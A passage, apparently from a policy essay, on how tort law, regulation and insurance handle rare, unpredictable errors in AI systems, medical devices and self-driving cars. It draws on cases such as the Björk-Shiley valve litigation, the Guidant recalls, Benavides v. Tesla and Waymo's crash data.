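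Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force, but says it is arguably wrong to make a victim with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He also expects victims to look for evidence of misconduct even when they don't need it, because it can increase the damages they receive. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly before releasing it.

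Lawsuits are best at revealing what a company already knows. Because some safety staff had objected, the Raine family could allege that managers overruled them. If System B's developer has never sorted its errors by type of case, a victim's lawyer can't find the results in its files. A court might order the company to sort them, as European courts will be able to do under the new directive. Otherwise, searching a company's records more thoroughly gives its managers more reason not to create such records.

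### Whether releasing an unpredictable system can be careless

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence cannot deal with errors that nobody knows how to prevent. As Ramakrishnan reports, Weil argues in an unpublished 2026 paper that courts applying negligence ask whether the defendant left out a reasonable precaution, not whether a careful defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. If a failure comes from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", courts can't identify a precaution the defendant should have taken. Weil therefore wants strict liability for the most advanced AI.

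This argument rests on a distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) is an early comparison of the two rules' incentives. Suppose a truck driver takes a much longer route because the scenery is nicer. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk for very little benefit, but few judges would let a jury call the driver negligent for that. Under strict liability, the driver would have to weigh the scenery against the damages for any accidents.

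Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a system with a large remaining risk can itself be careless. Courts already accept this for other products and activities. In 2014, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, a judge wrote that people shouldn't play cricket at a ground if they can't play there without creating a substantial risk.

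He concedes that courts sometimes dismiss such claims before they reach a jury, often because society accepts the activity. But he doubts that courts would be as lenient about a dangerous AI system as about driving. Telling jurors that nobody could have prevented a model's behaviour might even lead to punitive damages. He found no AI developer that had used that defence against a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

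Ramakrishnan's argument is persuasive for systems that do more harm than good. But the dose-checker has caught thousands of errors and lets very few through. Releasing it was reasonable by any ordinary standard, so the family can't win by challenging the release. Weil's objection therefore still applies to rare errors in useful systems, although a better alternative such as System A would weaken that objection.

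Ramakrishnan accepts this gap because developers can't charge for all the good their systems do, so making them pay for all the harm may keep useful systems off the market. Suppose System B prevents $10 million of harm a year but earns its developer only $2 million after other costs. Under strict liability, the developer would owe $2.5 million and withdraw it. If System A earned the same amount, it would remain profitable, because reviews and remaining errors cost only $600,000. This objection to strict liability is weaker for a system whose errors people can predict and catch.

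### Defendants who cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it owns, so threatening it with a larger bill has no further effect. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability often handles it worse than negligence, and gives an example of a developer with assets of $5 billion that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Without precautions, the chance is 2%. The developer can choose among three safety programmes:

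- A basic programme costs $10 million and reduces the chance to 1%.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and reduces it to 0.5%.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and reduces it to 0.1%.

The comprehensive programme is best for society because it reduces safety spending plus expected harm to $400 million. A strictly liable developer instead weighs the cost of each programme against the chance of losing its $5 billion. Its safety spending plus expected loss is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one, so it chooses the basic programme.

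Negligence gives the developer another reason to spend money on care, because with enough care it keeps its assets even if the catastrophe happens. If courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer pays $50 million and owes nothing, which is better than the $60 million total for the basic programme. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would keep the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to choose the comprehensive programme, but on his figures that incentive is too small.

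He adds that a company's lawyers have more influence under negligence, because they can tell managers that good testing may save the company after a disaster. Under strict liability, testing helps only by making the disaster less likely or less costly.

Limited assets also weaken the incentive from strict liability, the only rule in the first table that favoured System A. Under that rule, a deployer with $1 million would lose all of it with System B and $600,000 with System A, so choosing System A would save it $400,000 instead of $1.9 million. A deployer with less than $600,000 would expect to go bankrupt with either system, so it would have no financial reason to prefer the one that flags its errors.

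## Medical devices that fail without warning

Courts dealt with rare, unpredictable failures in implanted medical devices long before AI. A heart valve can work perfectly for years and then break suddenly, while thousands of apparently identical valves never break.

### The Björk-Shiley heart valve

Between 1978 and 1986 Shiley, a Pfizer subsidiary, sold a mechanical heart valve called the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave. Metal struts held a disc that tilted to let blood through. In a few valves the outlet strut broke, killing about two-thirds of the patients affected. Harrison, Ibrahim and colleagues (2013), in *The Björk-Shiley Convexo-Concave Heart Valve Experience*, count 663 failures by 2012 among about 86,000 valves, just under 0.8%.

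Patients could have the valve replaced, but that meant more open-heart surgery. If the operation kills one patient in twenty and a fracture kills two in three, replacement lowers a patient's risk of death only if the valve has more than a 7.5% chance of breaking. The average valve's chance was about a tenth of that, and nobody could tell which valves would break. On these figures, replacing all 86,000 valves would have killed about 4,300 people to save about 440.

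Judy Khan was 33 when she received her valve in 1983. Two years later her surgeon told her that Shiley was recalling the group of valves it came from. Shiley's letter to doctors gave a fracture rate of 11 per 1,000 over three years, and her surgeon explained that a second operation would be riskier than leaving the valve in. Khan sued in 1986, although her valve still worked. Many other patients with working valves also sued. According to *Mass Tort Settlement Class Actions*, a study of five large settlements, they wanted the cost of replacing the valve, or damages for the added risk of death and the distress of knowing about it. Pfizer's policy was to settle all fracture cases confidentially.

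In *Khan v. Shiley Inc* (1990), the California Court of Appeal held that Khan had no claim for negligence, breach of warranty or strict liability because her valve had not malfunctioned. Her distress came from knowing that it might break. But the court let her fraud claim proceed, because a company can be liable for deceit even if its product works. Khan alleged that Shiley had hidden earlier fractures when at least six other mechanical valves were available.

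A year later, the Fifth Circuit rejected similar claims about a different valve in *Willett v. Baxter International, Inc* (1991). Surgeons had implanted about 19,614 of these valves, and 17 had failed. The patients' expert said that pockets of soot could form in the carbon during manufacture and weaken it. The judges agreed that a soot pocket might be a manufacturing defect, but said the possibility of one didn't prove that these patients' valves had it. They also doubted that a better warning would have changed the surgeon's decision, because he had operated even though the patients already faced a 4% yearly risk of death from other causes, and the valve added only another 0.03%.

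The judges added an economic argument against paying for fear. If the 17 patients whose valves failed receive damages, the maker adds the cost to the price and spreads a few large losses over 19,000 buyers, much as an insurer would. If all 19,000 receive damages for fear, each pays for their own compensation through a higher price, and lawyers keep part of it.

This argument is convincing on compensation, but it leaves out incentives. A maker that pays only for broken valves has some reason to look for the ones about to break, since a replacement costs it less than a death. It gains nothing from being able to tell the other 99% of patients that their valves are sound, although that would be the main benefit of a test for most of them.

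### What the Bowling settlement paid for

In January 1992 Pfizer agreed to settle a class action on behalf of patients around the world, most of whom had working valves. Each registered patient received $6,147 and each qualifying spouse $1,009. Pfizer also remained liable to compensate patients whose valves broke later. It put another $75 million into a separate fund, which the Los Angeles Times' *Settlement OKd in Shiley Heart Valve Lawsuit* described as money for valve-related research.

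*Bowling, et al, v. Pfizer Inc, et al* (2015), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, shows that the actual terms were broader. The fund could pay for research on detecting dangerous valves and on making replacement surgery safer, as well as for diagnostic tests and the surgery itself. By 2015 it had $18.6 million left. Gerard Batts, a patient in Switzerland, calculated that about $56 million had been spent and asked how much of it had paid for science. He suspected that lawyers and members of the supervising panel had gained the most. Judge Timothy Black quoted the question in his order but gave no figure. He wrote that reimbursing patients for surgery had cost only about $1.3 million in 23 years, so nearly all the money went to research, administration and fees, in unknown proportions.

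The research never produced a usable test. Harrison and colleagues, who sat on the panel, report that the panel supported attempts to listen for cracked struts, photograph them and analyse the valves' structure, but none of these worked on a large scale. In one X-ray programme, 39 patients volunteered and seven later had their valves removed. The images had been wrong about at least four of the seven, and one patient had open-heart surgery to remove a good valve. A final study at the Cleveland Clinic in 2014 also failed.

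These numbers were so small because researchers could check an image only by removing the valve. AI developers can check their systems much more easily, because an expert can reread thousands of scans or drug orders to see where a system went wrong.

The panel had more success with statistics. *Twenty-five-year experience with the Björk-Shiley convexoconcave heart valve* (Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2005) reports that the risk of fracture varied markedly with the valve's angle and size, and fell sharply as patients aged. By comparing each patient's estimated risk with the risk of surgery, the panel could identify the few patients, mostly younger men, who would probably live longer with a new valve. By 2015, only 46 of them remained in the class. Nobody could predict which of their valves would break, but doctors knew which patients to consider for surgery, much as the hospital with the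 dose-checker would know which 50,000 orders to reread.

The Bowling settlement is unusual because it paid directly for detection. The research money could not go back to Pfizer, so the company had nothing to gain from ending the search early. But the fund paid for the search whether or not it succeeded, and the people running it had little financial reason to stop. Most of the remaining money eventually went to the patients, a payment that the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio put at almost $17 million in 2020.

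### When the whole group counts as defective

European patients have a stronger claim over a device that still works. In 2005 the American company Guidant warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers might gradually decay, which could drain the battery early and stop the device without warning. It advised them to consider replacing the pacemakers and offered new ones free. Two German patients had their pacemakers replaced, and their health insurer sued for the costs, about €2,655 and €5,914.

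According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH gegen AOK Sachsen-Anhalt* (2015), both pacemakers had been destroyed without any test, so nobody could show that either had been failing. The insurer relied instead on an expert who put this model's risk of early failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* explains that Boston Scientific, which had taken over the importer, argued that safety should be judged by what a medical specialist would expect, since a specialist knows that no pacemaker is perfectly safe.

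The EU court disagreed. Patients with such implants are particularly vulnerable and may expect a very high level of safety. If devices in a group or production series have a potential defect, a court may treat all of them as defective without proof that the patient's own device was. The maker must also pay for replacement surgery where this is needed to restore the safety the patient was entitled to expect. (The new EU directive keeps the idea of a defective series.)

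A second insurer had sued over one of Guidant's implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart out of a dangerous rhythm. A magnetic switch in this model could stick and prevent the shock. Noerr's *Federal Court of Justice (also) rules on product liability for medical devices* (2015) reports that four of 46,000 devices had failed. Guidant's only advice to doctors was to turn off the magnet function. The EU court left the German courts to decide whether that was enough, and Germany's highest civil court sent the question back for more evidence.

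The ruling gives makers a reason to narrow the group of suspect devices. Suppose a maker has sold 10,000 suspect pacemakers and replacing each one costs €5,000, for a total of €50 million. If the maker can show that only 500 devices from one batch are at risk, the bill falls to €2.5 million, so it could spend a great deal on finding the batch and still save money. Under the California ruling, the maker would owe nothing for working devices, so narrowing the group would save it nothing.

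But a maker could avoid this bill without finding the bad devices, either by not looking for a raised risk or by recommending a cheaper remedy. Sanchez-Graells, in *Don't skip a beat*, criticises the second possibility. If the maker's recommendation affects whether it must pay for surgery, a doctor who thinks replacement is necessary may hesitate to contradict it, leaving the maker's judgement unchecked. He also expects makers to pass the cost on in higher prices, which some patients won't be able to afford.

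The rule also makes it less important to examine devices after they are removed. In the American valve research, each removed valve was valuable evidence of whether a test had worked. The German insurer could win its case without the pacemakers, and whatever engineers might have learned from them was lost.

It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to software. Noerr thinks the German court's brief treatment suggests a rule for implants only, and notes that neither court said how high the risk must be. The pacemakers could be compared with a normal failure rate. A dose-checker that passes one lethal order in ten million may have no such benchmark, particularly if it is the first of its kind.

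### What Guidant knew

In America, some of Guidant's defibrillators could short-circuit when a patient needed a shock. The company discovered in 2002 that one model, the Ventak Prizm 2 DR, had this flaw, according to the plea agreement described in MPR News' *Judge weighs concerns with Guidant plea* (2010). It fixed the flaw. In August 2003, it told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that its changes didn't affect safety or effectiveness, according to court documents summarised in DOTmed's *Judge Considers Guidant's $296 Million Guilty Plea*.

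The fix made new defibrillators less likely to fail but did nothing for people who already had the old ones. They and their doctors needed to know that the old model was dangerous. In 2004 Guidant learned of similar problems in two other models. That year a Spanish doctor checking a patient's defibrillator saw a warning that said to inspect one of its leads but didn't mention short circuits. The doctor sent the patient home, and the patient died of cardiac arrest a week later. Guidant then sent doctors packages about the warning but labelled them a "product update".

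Guidant pleaded guilty in 2010 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*), and the judge later imposed more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture and three years' supervision. Some patients objected that the deal gave them nothing directly. Prosecutors answered that the laws involved didn't provide for restitution and that most of the patients' civil claims had already settled. Shiley paid far less in 1994 to settle civil charges that it had lied to get its valve approved. It paid $10.75 million, plus up to $10 million for replacement surgery (The Wall Street Journal, 1994).

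Such penalties punish a company for hiding a weakness, which ordinary damages do only indirectly. On their own, they would also make it safer for the company not to know about the weakness. FDA rules reduce this problem by requiring device makers to investigate complaints, but this works only if somebody complains. A patient collapses when a defibrillator fails to fire, but when an AI system approves a bad order, the death may look like the result of the disease, and nobody may think to complain about the software.

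### Approval as a shield

Some device makers in the United States have a defence that does not depend on how careful they were. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst while a doctor was using it to widen a man's artery. The catheter had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, in which the maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempts, or overrides, state tort claims that would impose different or additional safety requirements on such a device. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements and state law provides a matching claim.

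Courts had sometimes reached similar results earlier. Clinica's *Pfizer appeal denied in heart valve case* reports that a federal court dismissed most of a Björk-Shiley patient's state-law claims but let her pursue fraud and breach of warranty over how Pfizer had promoted the valve.

Most AI devices don't get this protection. Well over nine in ten reach the American market through a quicker route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed tort claims over a pacemaker lead cleared this way, because the FDA had compared the lead with an older device without setting safety requirements for its design. The Court later cited figures of about 1,200 hours for a premarket approval review and 20 for a 510(k) review. If the dose-checker had 510(k) clearance, its developer probably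 couldn't use preemption to defeat the family's claim.

If an AI system that handles drug orders had premarket approval, its developer would lose much of its financial reason to keep looking for patterns in the errors. As long as the developer followed the approved design and made the required reports, most claims that it should have built something better would fail. The premarket review would do little to make up for that lost incentive, because a trial covering 10,000 drug orders would have only a one-in-1,000 chance of including even one error that occurs once in ten million orders.

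### When a doctor misses the error

A doctor using an AI system can err by accepting a bad answer or overriding a good one. American courts judge both by the usual standard of what a competent doctor would have done, and the software's answer is only part of the evidence. If a radiologist and an AI system both miss a brain bleed, the patient can still win by showing that a competent radiologist would have seen it. The radiologist can read the scan without the AI, so Selbst's argument that it can't be careless to miss an undetectable error doesn't help the radiologist's defense much.

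Overriding a correct answer looks worse to a jury, as experiments by Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggest. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the design of their 2025 study. They asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The groups read different accounts of what the AI had found, and some also learned its error rates. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results for the brain bleed:

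| What the participants read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed than when there was no AI. The pattern was similar in the lung cancer case, where 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, compared with 63.5% when it had missed it too. The six-point difference between having no AI and having an AI that agreed with the radiologist could easily be chance, because each group would have only about 130 people if participants were split evenly.

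Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in both situations. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the rates made jurors more sympathetic to radiologists. The participants probably reasoned that if the AI rarely misses a bleed and missed this one, the bleed was likely hard to see. If half its flags are false, a sensible radiologist will dismiss many of them.

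Nobody can tell from these rates which scans the AI is likely to get wrong. So the experiment suggests that a hospital's lawyers should want a tool with published error rates, but it gives them no reason to pay more for one whose errors are predictable.

The result for false alarms may even weaken the incentive to act on warnings. In the earlier comparison, more than 95% of System A's flags were false alarms, but checking them was clearly worthwhile. A jury that was told only the 95% figure might excuse a reviewer who skipped them. The plaintiff would have to explain why warnings that are usually false can still be well worth checking.

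Without such figures, fear of liability could lead radiologists to follow AI flags they have good reason to reject, giving patients tests they don't need. A radiologist who overrides a correct flag risks a lawsuit with unusually good evidence against her, while one who accepts a false flag will often just order another test.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment by Bernstein's team with 282 participants, again using a hypothetical malpractice case. Participants were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan alone before reading it with the AI. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein suggests reading images twice as one possible way to keep AI from overriding clinical judgement.

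Having a radiologist and the AI each read every scan is more useful for finding errors than publishing an error rate, because it shows where the two disagree. A hospital could send those scans to another radiologist. But reading every scan twice takes time, and it won't reveal errors that both readers make. Double reading also leaves a record of each disagreement, which could help a patient's lawyer if the hospital ignores it.

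These findings come from experiments in which people read short descriptions of invented cases. Real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate before they decide, and many malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what lawyers should worry about than of how often radiologists will lose.

### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, accounted for 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

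Recalling software can be much cheaper than recalling implants, because the developer can often correct every copy with an update and nobody needs surgery. Developers therefore have less reason to work out which patients a fault affects. But an update can only correct a fault that engineers have identified, and the dose-checker's engineers found none. Withdrawing the whole system would expose patients to the thousands of errors it catches.

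Recalls probably also miss many rare errors, since somebody has to notice that the software was wrong. If a radiologist and an AI system both overlook a bleed, the hospital may record the radiologist's mistake and never report the AI's.

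## Self-driving vehicles and the statistics of crashes

A car crash is much harder to overlook than a missed brain bleed, and a company that runs driverless taxis knows how far they have driven, so it can calculate a crash rate per mile. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports that driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had 1.28 crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police.

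Nobody could have predicted which trips would end in a crash. But at that rate, a fleet that drives 10 million miles will average about 13 crashes and will usually have between 6 and 20. Over 200 million miles it will average 256, and the count will usually fall within 12% of that. This is the clearest example of aggregate predictability, a stable error rate over many cases. Human drivers as a group also have a stable crash rate, but they differ from one another, so one driver's miles are little evidence about another driver. The cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so each car's miles are evidence about all of them, although a single fault can also affect them all at once.

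A company's crash rate can change when it updates its software or moves to new streets. Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the drop could easily be due to chance, because there were only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second.

### Two rules for crashes nobody could forecast

In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the law professor Mark Geistfeld proposes judging a self-driving car's design by how the whole fleet performs, whereas courts judge human drivers by what they did on one occasion. His reason is that the maker designs the driving of the whole fleet. Under his rule, a crash doesn't make the vehicle defective if the maker has tested it fully and it is safe enough overall (he suggests at least twice as safe as conventional cars).

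The maker would still have to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Geistfeld proposes disclosing the insurance premium, because telling buyers only that the car may crash is useless. Suppose a car crashes once in 500,000 miles, the average crash costs $50,000, and the owner drives 10,000 miles a year. The expected loss is then $1,000 a year, which a buyer can compare with the figure for another model.

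The maker would remain strictly liable for malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It could also be liable for an unreasonable design, or for protecting its customers at the expense of bystanders.

As in the dose case, the two sides may disagree about what counts as a malfunction. If a neural network misjudges a cyclist once in a hundred million miles, the maker will call the error part of the disclosed risk, and the cyclist will call it a malfunction.

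Abraham and Rabin (2019), in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would avoid that dispute by dropping the requirement to prove a defect. They summarise the plan in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. Makers of highly automated vehicles would pay assessments into a national fund that would compensate people for bodily injuries from crashes, whatever the cause. They expect ordinary product liability to become "inordinately difficult to apply" once most remaining accidents involve these vehicles.

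Both rules reward a lower crash rate. Suppose a maker discovers that half of its crashes happen at junctions when the sun is low. In the example above, the premium stays at $1,000 if the maker does nothing, and falls to $500 if its cars avoid those junctions at those times. A robotaxi company can make that change itself, because it both develops the software and chooses the routes. System A's developer, by contrast, relied on customers to review its flags, which were otherwise worthless.

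The reward for such a discovery under Abraham and Rabin's plan would depend on how the fund sets its assessments. Suppose ten makers of equal size pay into the fund, and one of them could spend $3 million a year to prevent $10 million of injuries. If the fund bases assessments on market share, that maker's payments fall by only $1 million, so it loses money on the precaution. If the fund bases them on each maker's own claims, its payments fall by the full $10 million.

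Under Geistfeld's rule, the maker gains if buyers compare premiums. But premiums reflect only the losses insurers have to pay. If a sound, fully tested car hits a pedestrian and nobody is liable, the premium doesn't reflect the pedestrian's injury, so buyers have no financial reason to prefer a car that is better at avoiding pedestrians.

### The insurer pays first in Britain

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 closes that gap by requiring the insurer to compensate people injured in an accident that an insured car causes while driving itself, including the person in the driver's seat. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. Compensation can be lower if the victim was partly to blame, and an owner who failed to install an update they knew was safety-critical may lose cover for their own injuries.

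The insurer can then claim the money back from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer. It still has to prove negligence, or a defect under a 1987 Act based on the old European directive. Any argument about defects is therefore between two companies, after the victim has been paid.

An insurer is also better placed than a family to win that argument, because it may have hundreds of crashes involving the same model to study, rather than one. If these cluster at roundabouts in heavy rain, the insurer has evidence for a claim against the manufacturer and can charge more for cars driven in such places. But if finding these patterns and disputing claims with manufacturers costs more than it recovers, the insurer may simply raise everyone's premium.

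The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds an authorisation system. A company has to take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the safety standard is that of a careful and competent human driver. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. Their investigations could reveal weak points that neither an insurer nor a manufacturer would have paid to find, though a manufacturer may still hesitate to volunteer evidence that could help an insurer.

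The insurance provisions took effect in 2021, but they apply only to vehicles that the government has approved as self-driving. The government said in 2025 that it aimed to bring the whole 2024 Act into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026. There isn't yet a record of claims to show whether insurers look for patterns or recover much from manufacturers.

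### What the crash and claims data cover

In 2024 Waymo and Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, compared liability claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles in four American cities with claims against human drivers, adjusted for the areas where the cars drove. Waymo had nine property claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the reductions as 88% and 92%. Compared with human drivers in recent cars, which often have automatic braking and similar aids, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

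Claims roughly track who was responsible for a crash, so they are more useful to an insurer than a count of all collisions. Waymo's head of risk and insurance, Tilia Gode, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay them for other reasons too. The small number of claims is a larger problem. With only two injury claims, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 72% to 99% because of chance alone.

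Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, read 736 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government. They judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. Most were too minor, but Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo's car was the main contributor to five of these, and possibly to another five.

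The newest figures are Waymo's own, which run to June 2026.

| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Property claims | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Injury claims | 2 | 26 | 92% |
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million | Crashes people would report to police | 64 | about 203 | 68% |
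| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

The reduction in serious crashes is too large to be luck, but because there were only three such crashes, it could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The institute's researchers found no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time. A fleet would need to drive roughly 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate was lower than human drivers'.

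Waymo's apparent safety advantage depends as much on the human baseline as on its own record. Teoh and colleagues estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, whereas Waymo gave more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most and added an estimate for unreported injuries. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below its baseline but only about 47% below the other. The cars look safer either way, but an insurer setting premiums would have to know which baseline to trust.

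Some of the difference in injuries also has little to do with driving, because nobody was aboard 31 of the 64 cars in the institute's sample and there were fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a fleet could do better than that average and still fall short of the British standard.

All three comparisons depend on mileage data that Waymo supplied. No other American robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, had 41 qualifying driverless crashes, fewer than Waymo's 64, but nobody can calculate its crash rate without its mileage. American rules require companies to report certain crashes but not how far their cars have driven, so a company with a poor record can keep its crash rate private.

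### Charging by the automated mile

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that, starting in Arizona, it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual price per mile when Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software was driving. The driver still has to supervise the software. Lemonade uses data from the car to tell which miles the software drove.

The insurers' association NAMIC is more cautious. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports its view that insurers need credible loss data before they can rate automated miles differently. They would have to know how often crashes happen, how severe they are, what causes them and what repairs cost. Repair costs could matter a good deal, since a minor bump can destroy an expensive sensor. Insurers can't use Waymo's record to answer these questions for Tesla, which uses a different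 system and relies on a human to catch its errors.

Even Waymo's record may poorly predict its crash rate in a city it has just entered. Teoh and colleagues found that its crash rate was 76% below human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above, though that figure is based on just two crashes. Actuaries handle such gaps with credibility weighting, which blends a fleet's own record with a more general rate. Suppose a fleet has had 1 crash per million miles elsewhere, and human drivers in the new city have 4. An insurer that gives the fleet's record a weight of 70% would assume 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 crashes per million miles. It would then adjust that estimate towards the fleet's actual local rate as miles accumulate.

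A flat discount for automated miles encourages drivers to use the software everywhere, including where it is weakest. An insurer that recorded road type and weather could charge less for an automated mile on a motorway than at a busy junction. This would give drivers a reason to take over in riskier conditions and Tesla a reason to improve its software for them. But insurers would need data on far more crashes to estimate these separate rates than to estimate a single average.

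### Benavides v. Tesla

A low average crash rate may not protect a manufacturer that knew where its system was likely to fail. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which could steer and control speed but required the driver to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

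In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that jurors thought the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped drivers become inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what a distracted driver did.

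The plaintiffs said Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but still let drivers use it on other roads. By their account, the crash was a predictable error, even though nobody could have forecast that McGee would drop his phone at that intersection, because Tesla knew what kind of road Autopilot was more likely to fail on and could have disabled it there. A low crash rate across all Autopilot miles would be a weak answer to this claim, since most of those miles may have been on roads that suited Autopilot.

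The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Tesla (*Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). The brief opposes any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court accepts that argument, manufacturers will have less reason to keep their software off roads it can't handle, at least until competitors do the same.

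Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. If the limit were based on Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $170 million.

Tesla has settled other Autopilot claims before a court could decide them, and Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported a settlement in September. A settlement compensates the victims but leaves other manufacturers without a ruling on what they should do about a known weak point.

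### From one odd failure to a recall

After the institute published its study, Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by data from millions of miles. He warned against overreacting to "a single viral video" or an isolated incident. That advice is sensible for estimating a crash rate, but a single incident can also reveal a kind of error that the rate doesn't show.

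In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo taxi driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. American drivers must normally wait when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The federal safety regulator opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin reported about twenty similar incidents that its buses had recorded since the start of the school year. None of them injured a child, so they did not increase Waymo's injury rate.

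Waymo changed the software in November, and in December it formally recalled the earlier version, which had run on about 3,000 cars. As with medical software, one update could reach every copy. If 3,000 human drivers had the same bad habit, someone would have to find and retrain each of them.

The first incident looked like a freak event. Once the district had counted the other incidents, anyone could identify the dangerous situations in advance, because school buses are bright yellow and run at known times. The count also weakens Waymo's legal position if one of its taxis later hurts a child, because the company could hardly say it didn't know of the danger.

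The update didn't fully solve the problem, and the district reported further violations after Waymo installed it. The district had already asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while children were travelling to and from school, until the company could show that they would stop, but Waymo refused.

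## When an insurer can price a random error

Car insurers can profit without knowing which customers will crash, because everyone's premiums pay for the few who do. The same can work for AI systems, so an error that nobody could have predicted isn't necessarily hard to insure.

Cummins (2005), in *Should the Government Provide Insurance for Catastrophes?*, sets out the conditions under which private insurance works well:

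- The insurer covers many policyholders.
- One policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more likely.
- The losses of any one policyholder don't vary too widely.
- The insurer has enough data to estimate how often losses happen and how large they are, and to tell good risks from bad ones.
- The pattern of losses stays much the same from year to year.

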